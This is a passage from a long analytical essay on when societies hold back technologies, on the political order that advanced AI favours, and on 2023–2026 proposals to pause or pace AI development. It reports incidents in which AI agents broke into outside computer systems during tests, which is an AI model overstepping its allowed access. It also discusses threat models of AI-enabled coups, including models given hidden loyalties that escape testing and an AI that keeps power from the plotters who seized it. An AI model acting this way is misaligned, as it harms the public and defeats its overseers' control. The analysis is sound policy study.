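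*The Geoengineering Put* argues that the low cost would let one country suffering badly from heat act alone. Joshua Horton, Wake Smith and David Keith disagree. In the 2025 article announced in the Salata Institute's *New paper*, they concluded that only the United States and China could deploy the particles at scale over other countries' objections. Although that is little comfort to other countries, it seems more realistic, since a poor country would have to build the aircraft and keep flying them in plain view while stronger countries pressed it to stop.

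### How scientists and protesters held it back

For decades most climate scientists avoided the subject of solar geoengineering, partly because they feared that talk of a quick fix would weaken efforts to cut emissions, a problem economists call moral hazard. Doda (2014) found some support for this fear in an economic model. The prospect of geoengineering lowered the optimal level of emission cuts, but substantial cuts remained worthwhile even when geoengineering cost nothing.

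Paul Crutzen, a Nobel Prize-winning atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo on solar geoengineering in 2006 by publishing an essay about it. Scientists had been publishing one or two papers a year on geoengineering, and by 2009 they were publishing more than 50.

Field experiments met more opposition. In 2011 a British team planned to pump water up a hose to a tethered balloon to test equipment that might one day carry particles. The project, called SPICE, received hostile press coverage, and more than 50 campaign groups signed a letter against it. The team cancelled the test the next year. The lead scientist blamed a conflict of interest, because some of the engineers had applied for a patent on a stratospheric balloon.

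Harvard's experiment, SCoPEx, began in 2015. The researchers wanted to release a little chalk dust from a high balloon and measure how it spread and reflected light. They planned a first flight, without dust, to test the balloon over northern Sweden in 2021. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, joined Swedish environmental groups in demanding that Harvard call off the flight. About a month later the project's advisory committee put it on hold, and Harvard abandoned the experiment in 2024. That year the city council of Alameda, California, voted unanimously to halt a sea-spray test that it had first heard about from *The New York Times*.

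Opponents often argue that nobody has shown the technology to be safe. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, points out that the evidence is missing partly because opponents have blocked even small experiments. This is fair, but a small test of how chalk dust spreads could not have settled the larger worries about rainfall or who would be in charge.

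International resolutions have probably mattered less. In 2010 the parties to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity called on governments not to allow geoengineering that might affect biodiversity until there was an adequate scientific basis for it, except for small scientific studies. IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) calls this a de facto moratorium on large-scale use. But the decision is not legally binding, and the United States never joined the convention. Switzerland proposed an expert review at the UN Environment Assembly in 2019 and again in 2024, but withdrew the proposal both times because governments could not agree.

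### Companies, field trials and state bans

A norm among university scientists does little to restrain a company with its own money. In 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets began launching balloons of sulphur dioxide in Mexico and selling "cooling credits" to the public. Mexico announced that it would ban the practice, so the company moved its launches to Nevada and California. By 2025 it had released about a tenth of a ton of sulphur dioxide, roughly one 200-millionth of what Pinatubo released. The launches have no measurable effect on the climate, but they show that a company that ignores the norm faces few obstacles.

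Stardust Solutions, an American-Israeli company founded in 2023, is more serious. Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026) reports that it has raised $75 million, is developing its own particles and wants governments as customers. According to IO+, it planned to start outdoor experiments as early as April 2026, and Douglas MacMartin, a climate engineering researcher at Cornell, thought it was moving far too quickly. Poulin found it unclear whether any tests had taken place. Legal Planet's *Should Private Firms Be Involved in Cooling the Planet?* (2025) counted at least three other private firms interested in such particles.

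Governments are paying for research too. Australia has funded tests of cloud brightening over the Great Barrier Reef since 2016. In 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £57 million to 26 projects, a few of which may include small outdoor experiments. *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, from the campaign site Geoengineering Monitor, lists about €127 million in new funding for 2025, about 40 percent of it for Stardust.

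Tennessee and Florida have banned the deployment of solar geoengineering, and many other US state legislatures have considered bills. Poulin traces much of this legislation to the "chemtrails" conspiracy theory, which holds that aircraft secretly spray the population with chemicals. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* (2026) opposes state and federal bans on research. A society can have good reasons to refuse this technology, but a ban that voters support because of a false story may not last once they stop believing it. A ban on research would also prevent people from finding better reasons to refuse the technology.

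Solar geoengineering is becoming respectable, although a few years ago hundreds of researchers signed a proposed Non-Use Agreement that called for an end to public funding. In October 2026, more than 250 people attended a three-day summit in Reykjavik on deliberately altering the climate (Heatmap, *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland*, 2026). That December, Kushnir wrote in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (2026) that the world had still not decided whether to use the technology.

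### Three surveys of restraint

Geoengineering is one of three cases that AI Impacts has investigated for a larger collection, the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project examines when ethical concerns or risks to others can outweigh large incentives to pursue a technology. A case qualifies if somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of downsides that would not directly affect them. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading.

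The other two cases are nuclear power and human challenge trials. In a challenge trial, doctors give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them, instead of waiting to see who catches the disease. Korzekwa thinks such trials might have brought Covid vaccines into use more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives. He attributes their rarity to medical ethics and to the review boards that must approve research, whose members can expect blame for a trial that goes wrong and little credit for one that goes well. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives these values for the three cases:

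| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone |
|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | Global organisations, large countries | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Challenge trials | Drug companies, review boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives for Covid-19 |

The page also lists 11 plausible cases that AI Impacts has not investigated, including airships, fracking and the use of nuclear explosions in construction.

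Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, collected many more examples in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Some are long delays, such as English investors' neglect of mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Others are projects that governments dropped, such as nuclear-powered aircraft and an early Soviet computer network. Maas also counts about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. He suspects that such lists miss many cases, because people remember weapons that were built more easily than those that were only planned.

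Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether protest had ever helped to stop a technology. He spent two to four hours on each of six topics and gave his own estimate of how much protest had mattered:

effect of protest = chance of the outcome with protest − chance without it

| Outcome | Estimated effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
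| Britain tightens its emissions targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Harvard's SCoPEx cancelled | 30–60 |
| Europe stops approving new genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| SPICE cancelled | 10–30 |
| Germany phases out nuclear power | 10–30 |
| Sweden gives up its nuclear weapons programme, 1960s | 1–15 |

These are rough guesses, as Harrison makes clear. He also discloses that he has taken part in protests against AI himself.

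### Problems with the lists

All three surveys start from cases where restraint seems to have occurred, so they can't show how often it occurs. AI Impacts lists 14 cases, including those it has not investigated. If people have faced 20 such temptations, they resisted 70 percent, but if they have faced 1,400, they resisted 1 percent. Maas is probably right that the lists leave out forgotten projects, but they also leave out all the technologies that people worried about and built anyway.

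Harrison's study has the same problem with protests. It includes Germany's nuclear phase-out but not the protests at Diablo Canyon, where several thousand arrests did not stop the reactors from opening. To find out how often protest works, a researcher would have to list protests before looking at how they ended.

Maas's list of nuclear weapons programmes is a partial exception, because it includes programmes that succeeded as well as ones that failed. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, so between 71 and 76 percent of the programmes left no lasting arsenal. That rate is high, but it includes states that only considered building a bomb, and some states gave up because an ally promised to protect them or threatened to stop helping them.

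Other technologies on the lists were bad investments. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous, and airships could not compete with aeroplanes. Harrison sensibly set aside the American supersonic airliner, because technical trouble and rising costs may have mattered more than protest. AI Impacts tries to exclude such cases by requiring that the downsides fall on others, but its examples fit that test imperfectly. A country that dims the sun risks its own harvests, and Germans feared a nuclear accident in Germany. Korzekwa is mainly unsure who could have collected the gains. A drug company might have earned little extra from selling its vaccine a month earlier, in which case it had little incentive to do so.

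The lists also mix technologies that societies refused with ones that were only delayed. Maas includes the flying shuttle among his delays, but weavers went without it for thousands of years because nobody had thought of it. Even geoengineering may only be delayed. Korzekwa is not surprised that nobody has deployed it yet, since it works quickly and the harm from warming is still fairly low, though he thinks this does not explain the lack of research. Harrison replies to a similar objection that even a short pause can be valuable. That is true, and a deliberate pause is a real limit, but a society that has not yet thought of a technology is not limiting it.

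The causes are often uncertain even when the restraint is real. AI Impacts credits climate scientists and environmental groups with stopping both balloon experiments, while the SPICE team pointed to the patent. Chemical companies accepted limits on CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, after protests and boycotts, but DuPont also expected to profit from selling substitutes. A few hours of reading isn't enough to separate such causes. The three surveys also come from people who wanted to know whether anyone could slow down AI, which may have made them more likely to notice hopeful examples.

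### What remains after the corrections

The surveys still refute the claim that people always build whatever is feasible and valuable. Germany closed working reactors at great expense, and Harvard's scientists gave up an experiment they had planned for years. Both cases count as evidence even if AI Impacts' larger estimates are wrong. But the surveys don't provide a reliable estimate of how likely people are to hold back the next dangerous technology, and most of their cases are too recent to show that restraint can last for centuries.

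The surveys are more useful as a guide to where restraint has worked. In the best-documented cases, a few people controlled a step that developers could not skip, such as a review board's approval or a university's permission to fly a balloon, so opponents only had to persuade those people. Stardust does not need a university's permission, but it still needs a government to buy its particles.

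## The kind of political order advanced AI favours

If Winner is right, anyone who studies past restraint in the hope of slowing AI should also ask what political arrangement a society would be accepting or refusing along with the technology.

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models at a given time, includes the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A developer trains such a model by having computers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well, and then trains it further to answer questions or carry out tasks. This takes an enormous amount of computing power, or compute. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model on far less hardware than training required. People who disagree about AI's politics often focus on different parts of this process. Some focus on training, which favours large organisations,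 and others on how easily almost anyone, including a thief, can copy the weights.

### Winner and his readers on AI

Winner has said little about AI. He mentions it once in the preface to his 2020 edition, in a list of subjects where people now notice political artifacts, though he adds that innovation and oligarchy increasingly look like "fraternal twins". In about 2022 he told Górski and Jarosławski, in *We fertilize machines like bees to flowers*, that companies such as Apple had set the course of computing early, and that their success hid other possibilities, including cheap, publicly funded computing. He declined to call for limits on innovation as such, because he thought people should first decide what a good society is. In these remarks he treats computing as a flexible technology that people could have organised differently.

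Scholars who apply his argument to AI disagree about how flexible the technology is. Neff (2025), in *Can Democracy Survive AI?*, argues that AI has inherent tendencies towards centralisation and control. She points out that two American companies control 55 percent of the world's cloud computing capacity, and that British police used live facial recognition at a Beyoncé concert. But these examples concern who owns the computers and how the police use AI, and Neff ends by saying that alternatives exist. Her evidence better supports the claim that AI is compatible with central control than the claim that AI requires it.

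Williams (2026), in *On Bullshit Engines' Politics*, denies that AI's present forms are inevitable and explains how it can become biased. Older language programs represented words as points in a mathematical space, placed according to which words appeared near them in human writing. "Woman" ended up near "nurse" and "secretary" and far from "president" and "doctor". Developers also wanted cheap text, and one free source was a collection of more than 600,000 emails by 158 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed amid fraud. The collection contains slurs and messages rating pictures of women. The resulting bias is political in Winner's milder sense, as is the design of a bus that a wheelchair user cannot board. Nobody has to intend the bias, and developers can reduce it by choosing different text.

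In *Artificial Intentions*, Keymolen and van der Haak (2026) think Winner's stronger sense deserves more attention. They argue that a government adopting AI needs data, expertise and infrastructure, which leads it to partner with private companies that then gain influence over public affairs. This is probably true of most governments today, but a ministry with its own engineers and computers would need such partners less.

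### What training at the frontier requires

George Orwell thought that complex, expensive weapons such as tanks suit despots, while cheap ones such as rifles suit democracies. In *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, an essay for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2025) applies this idea to language models. He thought ChatGPT looked like a tank when it appeared in 2022. By 2025 he saw reasons to hope that language models would turn out more like muskets, because more organisations could build them and people could run useful ones on their own computers.

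Much depends on the cost of training. A common rule of thumb for the number of arithmetic operations it takes is:

compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

In 2025 Swiss public institutions released Apertus, whose larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), so training it took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that Elon Musk's company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 80 times as many, to train Grok 4, released the same year. That training cost around half a billion dollars. Hardly any university could pay that much, but a large company or a rich government could.

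Frontier models require large organisations almost by definition, because the frontier is usually wherever the biggest spenders have got to. A more useful question is how long a given ability stays expensive. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods were halving the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continued for four years, there would be six halvings, and the same performance would need 1/64 of the compute. Cheaper chips would reduce the cost further.

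Several companies, including Meta in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, have published the weights of large models for anyone to download. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. The estimate depends on which tests are used, and the gap may have changed since. Publishing weights spreads the ability to use a model much more than the ability to train one, and a company that publishes one model can still withhold its next one.

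Training does not seem to require secrecy. Apertus's developers published their code and the recipe for their training data along with the weights. Companies keep their methods secret mainly to stay ahead of competitors. Training also does not need anything like the absolute authority of the captain on Engels's ship, because a disagreement during a training run may waste a lot of money but will not endanger lives. Strict control becomes much easier to justify if it would be dangerous for the finished weights to be leaked or stolen.

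### Guarding weights like plutonium

Ayres's argument about plutonium began with the risk of theft, and it also applies to the weights of an AI model that could help someone make a biological weapon or shut down a power grid. Weights are in some ways harder to guard than plutonium. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A thief who copies the weights leaves the originals in place, so a stock check would not reveal the theft.

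*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, lists 38 ways to steal weights and describes five levels of security against them. It advises developers to give fewer people access and to guard against disloyal employees. The same year, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the American government would eventually run the leading AI project and move its researchers to a secure site. An AI company run this way would closely resemble a weapons laboratory, and its staff could face questions like those Kerr-McGee asked its plutonium workers.

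Whether controls would reach ordinary citizens depends on how much hardware a catastrophe would require. If one copy of a model running on a few machines were enough, a government would have reason to identify and watch everyone who uses a capable model, and perhaps to restrict powerful home computers. If it took thousands of copies working together, the government could instead watch the owners of large data centres, who are few and cannot easily hide a building that uses as much electricity as a town.

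The house-to-house searches that Ayres feared would be pointless for stolen weights, because a thief could send copies abroad within hours. The pressure to control people, and to stop companies from publishing weights, would therefore come before any theft. But there are less intrusive options, as there were for plutonium. Companies could have spiked plutonium to deter thieves, and AI developers can try to leave the most dangerous biology out of the training text. Governments can also require firms that sell synthetic DNA to check their orders. So dangerous weights, like plutonium, would not necessarily force a state to watch its citizens.

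Withholding a model's weights from the public reduces users' privacy even if the state never gets involved. If people can use a model only on its owner's servers, the owner can see what they send it. As Stanley points out, that may include private documents and conversations with a chatbot that serves as a therapist.

### Ruling without many helpers

Every ruler so far has needed the help of many people. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners seized power in Moscow and gave up within three days, partly because soldiers and KGB commandos would not storm the parliament building. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection against coups.

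1. People who want to seize power, or keep it illegally, need soldiers, officials and workers, some of whom may refuse.
2. AI systems become able to do most of this work.
3. Whoever controls the systems can make them loyal to one person or a small group, either openly or through a hidden loyalty that tests fail to find.
4. A few people have sole access to the most capable systems.
5. These people can then take power with very little human help.

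Suppose, for illustration, that each helper independently has a 1 percent chance of exposing the plot. The chance that nobody exposes it is then about 0.7 percent with 500 helpers (0.99^500) and about 82 percent with 20 (0.99^20). Real soldiers and officials influence one another, so the exact figures mean little, but a plot that needs far fewer people is much more likely to stay secret.

If the plotters run a company, sole access is the weakest step. Where competitors are only months behind, the army, the police and other companies will have similar systems and can use them to resist. A president would not need better AI than anyone else, because he could already have legal command of the systems that had replaced his soldiers. In his case the most doubtful step is replacing the soldiers, which would take huge numbers of robots and automated weapons. A legislature could object in budget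 votes over several years. Officials who work at computers would be easier to replace.

The plotters would also have to trust their AI. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that they could not easily use people to control it while it seized power for them. If they were even slightly wrong about its loyalty, it might not hand the power over. This risk should deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one could go ahead and lose control of the country to the AI.

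According to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), present AI systems do not create authoritarian practices, but they can extend the reach of these practices, cut their cost and make it harder to hold anyone accountable, including in democracies. For example, a security service that uses AI to read messages needs fewer informers, although it still needs officers to make arrests.

Most of the remedies that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose involve redesigning AI or sharing control of it. Developers would train their models to refuse to help with coups, outside auditors would search for hidden loyalties, and several institutions would have access to the most capable systems. These measures seem sensible, but they have to work together, because someone who has a model's weights can train it to stop refusing.

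### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose power even if nobody tried to take it from them. According to the paper, economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and shopping, and because these systems need human work to function. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 percent of spending, and about 60 percent of national output has gone to workers for over a century. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work.

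If AI could do people's work better and more cheaply, companies that kept their human staff would lose business to those that did not. Governments would add to the pressure to replace staff, since they tax and regulate human labour much more heavily than software. Young people would have less reason to train for jobs they expected machines to take. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and companies that profited from AI could use the money to influence the laws and opinions that might have stopped them.

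In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live well on dividends or state payments but no longer decide what the economy produces. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues suggest ways to slow the process but write that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

The most doubtful part of this argument is the link between being needed and having influence. In his interview with Górski and Jarosławski, Winner recalled that four million enslaved people had picked the cotton for New England's factories. The American economy depended heavily on their work, yet they had almost no say in how it ran. People also don't always lose their influence when they stop working. Politicians pay close attention to pensioners, for example, because they vote.

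Oil states offer a rough test of what happens when a government needs little from most of its citizens, because it can live on oil revenue instead. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tend to be less democratic. But Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, has remained one. This suggests that a government that doesn't need its people's work can easily be unaccountable but doesn't have to be, and that the institutions in place before the money arrives matter a great deal. However, Norway still needs its people for everything except the oil revenue, so it is a weak test of what would happen if machines could do nearly all the work.

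Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one are technologically deterministic. They include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline, so they depict society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička argues that people respond to what they believe is coming. If depositors think a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs may organise, vote or fight long before it does. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of advanced AI.

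This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice the danger and resist. They reply that those who resist will lose out to those who don't, which is the competitive mechanism Dafoe described. Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues treat the outcome of a political struggle as nearly settled in advance. Opponents of a technology sometimes win, as they did when Germany closed its reactors. But opponents of AI would have to act fairly early, because a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, and tomato pickers lost that leverage once the harvester had replaced them.

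When interviewers asked Winner whether self-reproducing machines would make people redundant, he answered that much of humanity was already redundant and poor, and that new devices were unlikely to change this. He considers struggles over devices less important than basic social and political ones. This is a good reply to people who blame AI for existing inequality, but it is less convincing as a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, because if machines could do nearly all human work, even a fairly equal society would need a new basis for ordinary people's power.

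### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect much less dramatic change. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but left people in control. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them. Adoption takes decades even when invention is fast. Factory owners needed about forty years to gain much from electric motors, because they had to rebuild their factories and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to avoid systems they can't control, and many human jobs to consist of supervising AI. In a follow-up essay later that year, they explained that "normal" did not mean unimportant or predictable.

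*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), an article in *Science*, treats large models as means of organising culture and society rather than as intelligent agents in the making. On this view, the main political question is who runs them. The historian Jill Lepore, in a book discussed by Harvard FAS, argues that a handful of billionaires steer what she calls the "artificial state", although it appears to be driven by machines.

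A normal technology can still concentrate power. Stanley's worst case is that everyone comes to rely on models from a few companies, which he thinks would be dangerous even if progress stalled. Those companies could filter what people learn (perhaps unintentionally), exclude customers they or the government disliked, and record everyone's questions. *Intention Is All You Need* (2024), another paper that draws on Winner, calls "convergence" the politics of AI and connects it with a derivative, "stuck" culture.

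Evidence for slow adoption goes out of date quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by late 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of their working hours, and those figures can't show how fast adoption is now. AI companies can also use their own systems as soon as they finish training them. Slow adoption across the economy would help considerably against gradual disempowerment, because voters and unions would have time to respond. It would help much less against a coup, because only one government or company would need to adopt AI quickly.

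### Open weights and public models

Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies. They think this would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed to the same failures, and would rather strengthen society's defences. Many advocates of open weights agree. Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer can't alter that copy, take it away or read what its user types. A company can keep changing a model on its own servers, so the model's politics are less settled, as Longo and Coeckelbergh found with algorithms. Downloaded weights stay the same long enough for outsiders to examine them.

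Winner doubted a similar hope in the 1980s. In "Mythinformation", a chapter of *The Whale and the Reactor*, he criticised computer enthusiasts for assuming that access to information would give people power and make society more equal. He expected the largest gains to go to those who already had money and position. The same may be true of open weights. A free model is useful to a person with a laptop, but far more useful to a company with 100,000 chips. Open weights are a good answer to censorship and surveillance by a few providers. They would not prevent AI from replacing human work, and might speed this up by making it cheaper. If the weights are dangerous, publishing them also makes them available to people who would otherwise have to steal them.

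Public models also change who controls training. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre built Apertus on a publicly owned machine, so training a model of this kind evidently does not require a for-profit company. The developers trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages and left out websites whose owners had objected to this use. Like the rival French reactors that Hecht studied, Apertus shows that much the same technique can serve different institutions and aims.

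Apertus is weaker evidence about the frontier, because xAI used much more compute. Governments could fund a frontier model if they wanted to, perhaps by sharing the cost. European countries did this for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that cost several times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. But public ownership alone would not make a frontier model democratic. A dictator could also own one, and a state that trained the most capable model would have some of the same temptations as a company.

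### Refusing AI or redesigning it

Winner's grid, filled in for frontier AI, looks roughly like this.

| | Inside AI development | In the society around it |
|---|---|---|
| AI requires the arrangement | A large, rich organisation; guards and vetted staff if the weights are dangerous | Surveillance of ordinary users, but only if a single copy could cause a catastrophe and other defences fail |
| AI is strongly compatible with it | Private ownership, secrecy, partnerships between companies and governments | Rule by a few people; citizens who lose influence as institutions stop needing their work |

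Many complaints about AI concern who owns it and how it is designed today. Governments could break up or regulate the cloud companies, or pay for public models. Developers could choose better training text and publish more of their methods. A society could make these changes without giving up AI. Refusing AI because of biased training text would be a mistake, because the text can be changed.

Two of the claims are about AI itself, or at least AI above a certain level of ability. If machines could do nearly everything that soldiers, officials and workers do, rulers and employers would need other people much less, whoever owned the machines. If an AI model could help one person kill thousands, every copy would be dangerous, whether a company or a university had trained it. Redesigning the systems might reduce both problems, but nobody has shown that it would be enough. By Winner's standard,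 a democratic society would have good reason to refuse such systems if it could not find a way to keep them from concentrating power.

That is an argument for refusing certain abilities, and it does not apply to a translation program or a model like Apertus. But developers build weak and strong systems with much the same chips and methods, and they often learn what a model can do only after training it. A society that wanted to keep one kind and refuse the other would have to decide beforehand how much compute, or which test results, would be reason to stop.

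## Proposals to pause or slow advanced AI

The first widely noticed proposal to pause AI was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. It asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter used GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier, as the threshold instead of a compute limit or a test. It called on laboratories and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety rules, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly.

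More than 31,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter, which asked laboratories to pause training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no laboratory stopped. Elon Musk, who signed it, launched xAI that July. The letter argued that society had paused other dangerous technologies, such as human cloning. But hardly anyone was making money from human cloning, whereas ChatGPT already had about 100 million users.

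Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with it. Models at that time had little ability to deceive people or act by themselves, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. This is a fair point about laboratory research, but it is less fair to the letter calling for the pause as a whole, since governments could have used the time to build the institutions that Amodei now says they need.

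### Prohibiting superintelligence

In October 2025 the same institute published a much shorter statement about superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. The statement, printed in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be built safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". One signatory stressed in Asia Times that the statement called for a global ban, not another temporary pause.

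The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates. The idea also seems popular. A commenter on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) quoted a poll in which 64 percent of people thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. No government has adopted the ban. The statement also leaves open who would judge whether scientists agree. The "broad societal consensus" that scientists set as a condition for editing human embryos has the same gap.

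In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) drew on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties to design a worldwide moratorium on training AI with more than a set amount of compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published a more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid large training runs and some kinds of AI research until development could safely continue. No government has sponsored either draft, and MIRI's researchers acknowledged that the political will for theirs did not yet exist.

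### Pacing instead of pausing

In 2026 AI companies began to discuss slowing down. In June, a week after a similar statement by Anthropic, OpenAI called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

In July, 1,386 people who work at frontier AI companies warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools were for use if a slowdown ever became necessary.

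OpenAI endorsed the letter and hoped to help develop the tools, according to a statement reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi). In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), Congressman Gottheimer also backed the letter and called for mandatory rules.

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and that several companies' models had attacked outside computer systems during tests. He proposed three steps:

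1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in much the same way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, in particular China.

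Anthropic immediately committed itself to the evaluators. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But endorsing a slower pace does not commit a company to any particular speed, and Amodei had specified that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) made more specific proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, set a "speed limit" on AI that builds AI, and let a government agency block some models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the speed limit as a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which the agency could extend. During that period, a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop the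 next one, except for safety work.

The effect of the waiting period depends on the pace of development. If AI eventually became able to design and train its own successor in ten days, there could be 36 generations in a year without a limit, but at most three or four with a 90-day wait after each one. The rule would only slightly slow a company that takes six months to develop each model and can keep its older models working during the wait. It is therefore better described as a safeguard against runaway acceleration than as a way to slow present development.

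| Proposal | What stops | For how long | Who decides | What ends the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Training of models stronger than GPT-4 | At least six months | Laboratories, or governments if they fail to agree | A date |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | All development of superintelligence | No set limit | Left open | Scientific consensus and public support |
| MIRI's draft treaty, 2025 | Large training runs and some research | No set limit | The treaty's members | Their judgement that development is safe |
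| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Nothing yet | – | Governments, later | – |
| Amodei's first essay, September 2026 | Nothing outright; companies improve models more slowly | Perhaps a year or two of delay in total | Companies, then governments | Safety work catches up |
| Amodei's second essay, November 2026 | Use of a new model to build the next | 60 to 90 days per model | Congress and an agency | The wait expires |

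### What the laboratories halted

From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if it could not make a more dangerous model safe enough. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped this pledge, so that it would no longer pause on its own unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy therefore doesn't commit Anthropic to pause when competitors are close, which is when such a pledge matters most.

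Events soon led the companies to stop some work anyway. In July OpenAI discovered that its AI agents had broken into another company's systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this had forced the company to pause training. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks one kind of training, in which models practise tasks and receive scores before release. It delayed its largest planned run of this general kind until 28 August. After another incident in September, it halted most training and testing of its most capable models, stopped all use of them with outside tools, and said it would resume training only when confident in new safeguards. It also shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest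 AI model* attributes that decision to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers.

Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills in August and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that in November the company postponed the initial training of its next model until at least January. Dario Amodei, the CEO, said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if the company was not satisfied by January. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Anthropic also adopted its own 14-day waiting period, much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants Congress to require.

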